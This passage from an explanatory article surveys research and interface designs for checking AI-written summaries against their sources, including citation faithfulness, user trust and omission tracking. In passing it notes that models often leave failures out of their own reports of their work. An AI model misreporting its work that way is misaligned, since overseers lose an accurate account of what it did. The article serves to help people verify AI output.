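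Claims that match no page can also be true, because a model may have learned them in training. On ChatGPT, claims with no match averaged 2.84 out of 5 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that matched the nearest citation. A model can't have learned last week's complaints in training, so if a complaint in its summary matches nothing in a complete file, the model made it up.

### Did the model use the source?

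*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations, which support the claim, from faithful ones, which the model also used in producing it. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct but not faithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. Some systems do this by design, writing the answer first and then searching for pages to cite.

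The researchers tested Command R+, a model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. The model answered questions from Google users, using five Wikipedia passages for each question. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again. The phrase alone contained no information about penguins, so the model had no good reason to cite it.

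| Where the researchers added the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited before | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The model evidently matches words when it chooses what to cite, but it is less clear that it forms its answer first. A passage about penguins that ends with "Emperor penguin" might look like genuine support, and the model may have used it to form its answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed the added phrase doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that they studied only one model. The 57% is the rate for passages they had altered, so it doesn't measure what share of ordinary citations a model adds after forming its answer.

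Where a claim came from matters little to a manager who only wants to know whether the list is right. If complaint 3 is about a late parcel, the line about the parcel is correct, even if the model guessed it and found the complaint later. Likewise, the ChatGPT user with the scanned PDF could have used the two genuine quotations, even though the model had found them on the web.

Whether the model started with the claim or the source matters more for claims about the whole file. Suppose the summary says that customers like the new packaging and cites one who does. A model that started with the claim and looked for a match could easily pass over three customers who hate it. The claim would then be wrong even though the citation is accurate. Faithfulness also matters in law and medicine, where a reader may not be able to judge whether a difficult document supports the answer and has to rely on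 the model having used it properly.

### Do citations make people too trusting?

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, who rated AI search answers on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. Adding references raised trust, and it made no difference whether the references were valid or were invented or broken. The increase was significant for only three of the nine topics. References also led people to click more and spend longer on the answers, so they prompted some scrutiny too.

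*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot their own questions. The answers had no citations, one or five, and some participants saw links taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Participants trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones, unlike in Li and Aral's experiment, perhaps because a link from someone else's question is easier to recognize as wrong.

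Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). When they checked random links, they trusted the answer no more than one without citations (7.55 out of 10, compared with 7.73). Even a glance at the address may have been enough to cancel the citations' effect on trust, although the people who looked may already have been suspicious.

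Outside experiments, people seem to check sources even less. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. People clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary.

Google dismissed the research as having "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", PPC Land reported in July 2025. The method does have weaknesses. The researchers collected the search pages in April, after the visits, so the sources they looked for may not always have been the ones people saw. They also recorded no more than three sources per summary. These problems could have hidden some clicks, but probably not so many that checking is actually common. Many searches have answers that don't need checking, such as a film's running time.

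### Are citations worth having?

The case against citations is that they make false claims more convincing to the large majority of readers who never open them, but even mediocre citations are worth having for readers who check them, because they save time. Suppose a manager has a 100-line summary of 5,000 complaints, and each line cites a complaint number, but only 40 of the numbers are right. Opening all 100 cited complaints at 30 seconds each takes 50 minutes and confirms 40 lines, leaving the manager to search for the sources of the other 60. Without the numbers, the manager would have to search for all 100.

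Citations save much less work when the file has only 20 complaints, because the manager can read them all. They also save less when they point to a 50-page report without saying where to look. A short quotation helps there because the reader can search for it, and software can copy it directly from the record so that the model can't invent one.

A manager who won't open any of the complaints would be better off without the numbers, because "complaint 11" makes the torn coat look like something a customer reported.

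## How can an interface show the records behind a summary?

An interface can print the complaint beside the summary line that describes it, so the manager can compare them without opening anything. This helps only if the printed text comes from the complaints file. If the model writes both the line about the torn coat and the quotation supporting it, both may be invented. The software that holds the records should therefore supply everything the manager checks against, including quotations, counts and the list of files the assistant opened.

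The model still has to match each line of the summary to a record, and it can pick the wrong one. But users can spot a wrong pick from 20 real complaints much more easily than an invented quotation.

### Quotations that software copies

mattyyeung, in *Deterministic Quoting*, describes a method that the company Invetech was developing for healthcare. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Software splits the source into short passages and gives each one a unique reference.
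2. The model receives the passages with their references, and must give the reference for anything it quotes.
3. Software discards the quotation that the model wrote and keeps only the reference.
4. Software looks up the reference and prints the original passage in a blue box. If the reference doesn't exist, the quotation is invalid.

The text in the blue box never passes through the model, so the model can't change it. If the model made up a reference for the torn coat, the software would have no record to print.

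The model can still pick an irrelevant passage or write something false outside the box. In a test of 60 cases, the number with hallucinations outside the box fell from about seven (12%) to about one (2%). The test was small, private and run by the method's developers, so it is weak evidence that the method also improves the model's own writing. The guarantee about the quotations doesn't depend on that result.

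Anthropic launched a similar feature, called Citations, in January 2025. It is for developers, not for people using a chat window. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, warned that it "requires quite a bit of assembly". Anthropic's *Citations* explains that software divides a document into sentences, the model indicates which ones support a claim, and software extracts those sentences from the document. A developer can also divide the source into custom blocks, with one complaint per block, so that each citation leads to a complete complaint. Block numbers start at zero, so complaint 11 is block 10, and a developer who forgot this would show the manager the wrong customer's words.

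In an earlier version of the same guide, Anthropic promised that citations would always contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong record, such as a complaint about a kettle when the summary line is about a coat. Some lines may also have no citation. Anthropic warns developers that a request for data in a strict format may succeed but return few or no citations, and that the feature can't cite a scan without readable text. An interface should mark any line without a citation, because a reader may not notice that one is missing.

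Software can also look for an item's source without asking the model. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that extracts data from scientific papers into tables. SCILIRE compares each cell with the paper and shows how closely the words match. The match would probably be poor for an invented item, but it could also be poor for an accurate paraphrase.

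### Values that software fills in

When a summary draws on a table, software can fill in the values instead of the model. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one such method, SymGen. The model receives a table with named fields and writes a sentence with placeholders, such as "The customer waited {days} days for a {product}". Software then replaces the placeholders with "12" and "lamp". The model never writes the number, so it can't turn 12 into 21. If it names a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined".

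A placeholder can also contain a calculation. In one example, software adds a basketball team's points from two quarters to get its half-time score. Software could count the complaints labeled "delivery" the same way, avoiding the mistakes models make when they count by reading.

The model can still choose the wrong field, although researchers judged more than 99% of the placeholders correct in summaries of 20 basketball games. The words around the placeholders are a bigger weakness. For example, "The customer waited 12 days and was delighted" may be false even though the number is right.

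The researchers asked 60 people to judge whether summaries of basketball games matched a table of statistics. In the incorrect summaries, one value was wrong by no more than two. Some summaries had links that showed which field each number came from. With the links, people took 20% less time on average and were 5% more confident, but they were no better at finding errors. The researchers paid extra for correct answers, so people without links may have searched the table for longer. Links could make more difference for someone who might not do that, such as a busy manager.

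### Links from phrases to passages

Complaints and emails are mostly prose. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a way to link summaries to this kind of source. GPT-4 summarized a doctor's note, split the summary into claims, and matched each claim to a passage in the note. When a reader moves the mouse over a claim, the interface highlights the matching passage. An invented claim should have no link, or a link to a passage that contradicts it.

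The model adds the links after writing the summary. Medical experts checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly different in meaning and 12 wrong.

In the user study, 20 people answered questions about notes and summaries. Some summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and the questions about them required readers to notice where the summary and the note disagreed. Readers got 28 of 40 of these questions right with the links (70%) and 5 of 40 without them (12.5%). They also took less time with the links, an average of 1.8 minutes compared with 2.9.

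This is good evidence that links can help people catch errors, at least in short documents and when a question directs them to the right place. Medical notes are hard for patients to read, which may be why links improved accuracy here but not in the basketball study. The errors were contradictions and unsupported additions in summaries of real notes, so the study didn't test whether readers would notice a whole invented complaint. Such a complaint might have no link, so readers would have to notice the missing highlight.

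Two of the researchers later worked on a more detailed design, *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025). It splits each cited sentence in an answer into claims and shows how many passages support or contradict each one. It searches every source the answer cites for these passages, which helps when the nearest citation is the wrong one.

Fifteen students spent 10 minutes reviewing a claim with this interface and 10 minutes reviewing another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used gave the new design higher marks on five of six measures, including faithfulness to the evidence. The study measured how well people understood the evidence, not how many invented claims they caught. Because the time was fixed, it also couldn't show whether the design saves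 time.

Software can also test whether a link leads to enough evidence. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) asked three models which sentences their answers came from, then repeated the question with only those sentences. The models gave an equivalent answer 53% to 74% of the time. The researchers' system, BLIP, searches for a small set of sentences that reproduces the answer, at about the same cost as the original question.

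BLIP was developed partly for journalists who extract officers' names from long police records, where reading a few sentences instead of 35 pages would save a lot of work. But a model that misreads a witness as an officer may make the same mistake again when it sees only the sentence about the witness. BLIP would then show the journalist the sentence the mistake came from, which is useful as long as the journalist reads it.

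### Links to a recording

Some clinical software links AI-written notes to the conversations they summarize. According to Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence*, a clinician can select any text in a note to highlight the matching part of the transcript, then play the original audio.

The audio matters because a transcript can contain errors too. If a patient says "fifteen" and the transcript has "fifty", a note that repeats "fifty" agrees with the transcript, and a clinician can find the mistake only by listening to the recording. Abridge's page, a user guide, gives no figures on how many errors clinicians catch this way.

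The links start from the note, so they don't lead to anything the note leaves out. A clinician can search the transcript by keyword, but has to know what to look for.

### Records that no line covers

The manager's list has the same problem, so an interface that shows omissions has to start from the records. If each line identifies its complaint, the software needs only a subtraction:

complaints without a line = complaints supplied to the model − complaints that a line refers to

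Showing the records is harder when the summary is ordinary prose without record numbers. Traceable Text lets readers hold down a key to highlight every linked passage in the source. Anything left unhighlighted may be missing from the summary.

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that highlights what an AI's answer omits from research papers. It splits the papers and the answer into claims, matches them, and lists relevant unmatched claims from the papers on red cards headed "Claims omitted from answer". A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

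Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited AI-written drafts using PaperTrail and a simpler interface with source links. Their average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler interface. But they kept about as much of the AI's text with both, and they found PaperTrail less usable. One called it cluttered on a small laptop. They had only about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a question, so PaperTrail might do better if it were faster and users had more time.

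The study measured how much people changed the text, not whether they corrected its errors, and someone could fix a serious error by changing one word. Even so, the result suggests that making readers more suspicious doesn't necessarily make them edit more.

A map can show larger gaps in a summary. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a map that places similar articles close together and each summary sentence near the articles that best match it. In one example, the summary left out most of the science news, so its sentences clustered around business news, far from a group of 26 articles on dark matter and high-speed aircraft engines.

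The researchers tested two layouts against a plain list, using collections of 60 articles and the same evidence links. Eighteen people did 10 tasks with each. They averaged 8.61 correct answers with either layout and 6.33 with the list. A layout that followed the order of the summary cut the average time from 12.25 minutes to 8.24. People improved most at identifying topics and estimating how many articles covered them. Neither layout significantly helped people find an unsupported claim. A map would also do little to help someone find the kettle, because it is one complaint among 20 and not a missing topic.

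For an inbox, a list of every record the summary doesn't cover would be far too long, because it would include all the newsletters nobody wants summarized. *OmitEHR* (2026) addresses a similar problem in hospital records by estimating how likely a clinician would be to include a sentence's content and separately checking whether the summary covers it. It shows only the most important sentences that the summary doesn't cover. Anything it wrongly ranks as unimportant stays hidden. The complaints file doesn't need a ranking, because the manager asked for all 20.

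*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tests whether a summary covers a fact by changing that fact in the source. For example, software could replace "kettle" with "toaster" in the complaint and measure how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the existing summary. The probability should fall more if the summary mentions the kettle than if it doesn't. The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of summaries, with one summary in each pair covering a fact and the other omitting it. They found the signal useful, but it still depends partly on wording, so it isn't yet reliable enough for deciding which complaints to show the manager.

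### What did the assistant receive?

A list of uncovered complaints can include only the complaints that the software has found. If a search returns 17 of the 20, the other three will be missing from both the summary and the list of omissions. The interface therefore also needs a short statement of what the assistant received. The software should write it, since models often leave failures out of their own reports. For example:

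> Searched the Complaints folder for "complaint". Found 17 messages and supplied 17 to the model. One attachment did not open.

The statement has to show the search terms because it can't give the number of messages the search missed. The manager could see at once from the terms that a search for one word was too narrow. The statement should also use "supplied" instead of "read", because the software can identify what it put in the context window but not which parts influenced the summary.

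Such a statement is a proposal, but the tool log should already contain most of the information. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, lists what a record of a tool call should include: the tool, the terms the model gave it, the result, and how the result affected later steps. Software can easily save the first three, but the effect on later steps is harder to establish because it depends on what happens inside the model.

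*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) points out that users of commercial agents often can't see the tool calls. Showing the whole log may not solve this problem. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites earlier research which found that more detail can make an agent's behavior harder to understand.

In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people with experience of coding agents answered questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong. They answered more accurately and quickly with a visual display of the steps than with the original log. A shop manager without that experience may need an even simpler display.

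The display can also be too simple. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes test interfaces whose designers expected that ordinary users might want only the names of an agent's actions. But "Searched mail" looks the same whether the search found 20 complaints or none. "Searched mail: 0 messages found" is hardly longer, and it shows the manager that something may be wrong. The full log can be one click away for anyone who wants to investigate.

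### The complaints list, redesigned

Suppose the shop's software gives each complaint a random four-character code before passing the file to the model. The model must put a code on every line of its summary, and the software looks up each one. If the complaints were numbered from 1 to 20 instead, a made-up number could easily match a real one. Four characters drawn from a set of 32 give more than a million possible codes, so a random guess would match one of the 20 complaints only about once in 52,000 attempts.

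The manager now sees this at the top of the summary:

> The file contains 20 complaints, and all 20 were supplied to the model. In the summary, 17 lines have a valid code and 3 do not. Three complaints have no line.

Below it are the 20 lines, five of which appear here:

| Model's description | Code | Customer's words, copied by software |
|---|---|---|
| A parcel came a week late | 7QKD | "It turned up a week after you promised" |
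| A lamp took 12 days to arrive | M3XA | "I waited 12 days for this lamp" |
| A coat had a torn lining | None | No complaint found |
| A courier was rude | B8RT | No complaint found |
| A discount code did not work | None | No complaint found |

The software then lists the complaints that no line refers to:

| Code | Customer's words, copied by software |
|---|---|
| W5HN | "You have charged my card twice" |
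| 4PZC | "The kettle arrived with a crack in it" |
| K9VE | "I am still waiting for my refund" |

The model has made the same mistakes as before, but the manager no longer has to search for them. The three invented complaints have no customer's words beside them, and the manager can reply to the three real customers.

Parts of this screen already exist, though not necessarily together.

| Part of the screen | Who supplies it | Status |
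|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | The model | In products |
| Customers' words | Software, from a position the model chooses | In products, including Anthropic's Citations |
| Counts | Software | Tested in research systems such as SymGen, and easy to add |
| Complaints without a line | Software | Research prototypes show omissions from prose, and codes make this simpler |
| Statement of what the model received | Software | Proposal |
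| Tool log | Software | In some products, often only in part |

### A real code on the wrong complaint

All 20 codes are in the model's context window, so it doesn't have to guess them. As with numbered complaints, it could attach the codes for the kettle, the double charge and the missing refund to its three invented lines. The software would then report 20 valid lines and no omissions, although the summary would be just as wrong as the original one.

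The codes prove that a complaint exists, but the description may still not match it. The manager would now see "A coat had a torn lining" beside "The kettle arrived with a crack in it", and anyone who read both would notice the mistake. A checker could also compare each pair.

The interface could also show customers' own sentences instead of the model's descriptions. The model would give the position of one sentence in each complaint, and software would copy that sentence into the list. The model might pick a useless sentence, such as "I have been a customer for many years", but the list could not include a coat that no customer mentioned. For a list of 20 complaints, the copied sentences may be all the manager needs.

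### What the extra information costs

If each quotation is about 15 words long, the redesigned list has about 300 extra words, which take a minute and a half to read at 200 words a minute. That seems worthwhile when reading the whole file would take 10 minutes. Hiding the quotations behind links would shorten the list, but people rarely click on sources, so a manager would probably never see the quotations.

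A line that combines many complaints needs a different layout, because a link to one record supports very little of the claim. For "Eight customers complained about late delivery," software can count the codes attached to the line and let the manager open all eight records. With 800 complaints, it could show a few at random, because examples the model picks may be unusually striking or convenient.

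The complaints may also support the line in different ways. One customer may say that a parcel came late, while another writes "still nothing", which requires some interpretation. *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues that interfaces should show how a source supports a claim, not just that it does. Labels such as "stated" and "inferred" would help the manager decide which complaints to open, but a model would probably have to assign them and could get them wrong.

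An email that raises two problems needs a code for each one, or the software will count the whole email as covered when the summary mentions only one of them. But someone has to divide up the emails first, and a model given that job may miss the second problem.

Showing records also creates privacy risks. Complaints can contain names, addresses and health details, and a manager who forwards the summary to a supplier would forward the quotations too. Software can reduce the risk by fetching each record only when someone with permission opens it. A supplier without permission would then have to trust the summary or ask the manager to check it.

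Tool logs need similar care. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) examines what someone could learn about a user from an agent's tool calls and their results, without seeing the conversation. A manager's log might include searches for an employee's sick leave as well as for complaints. The interface should let the manager see the log, but shouldn't include it by default when the summary is shared.
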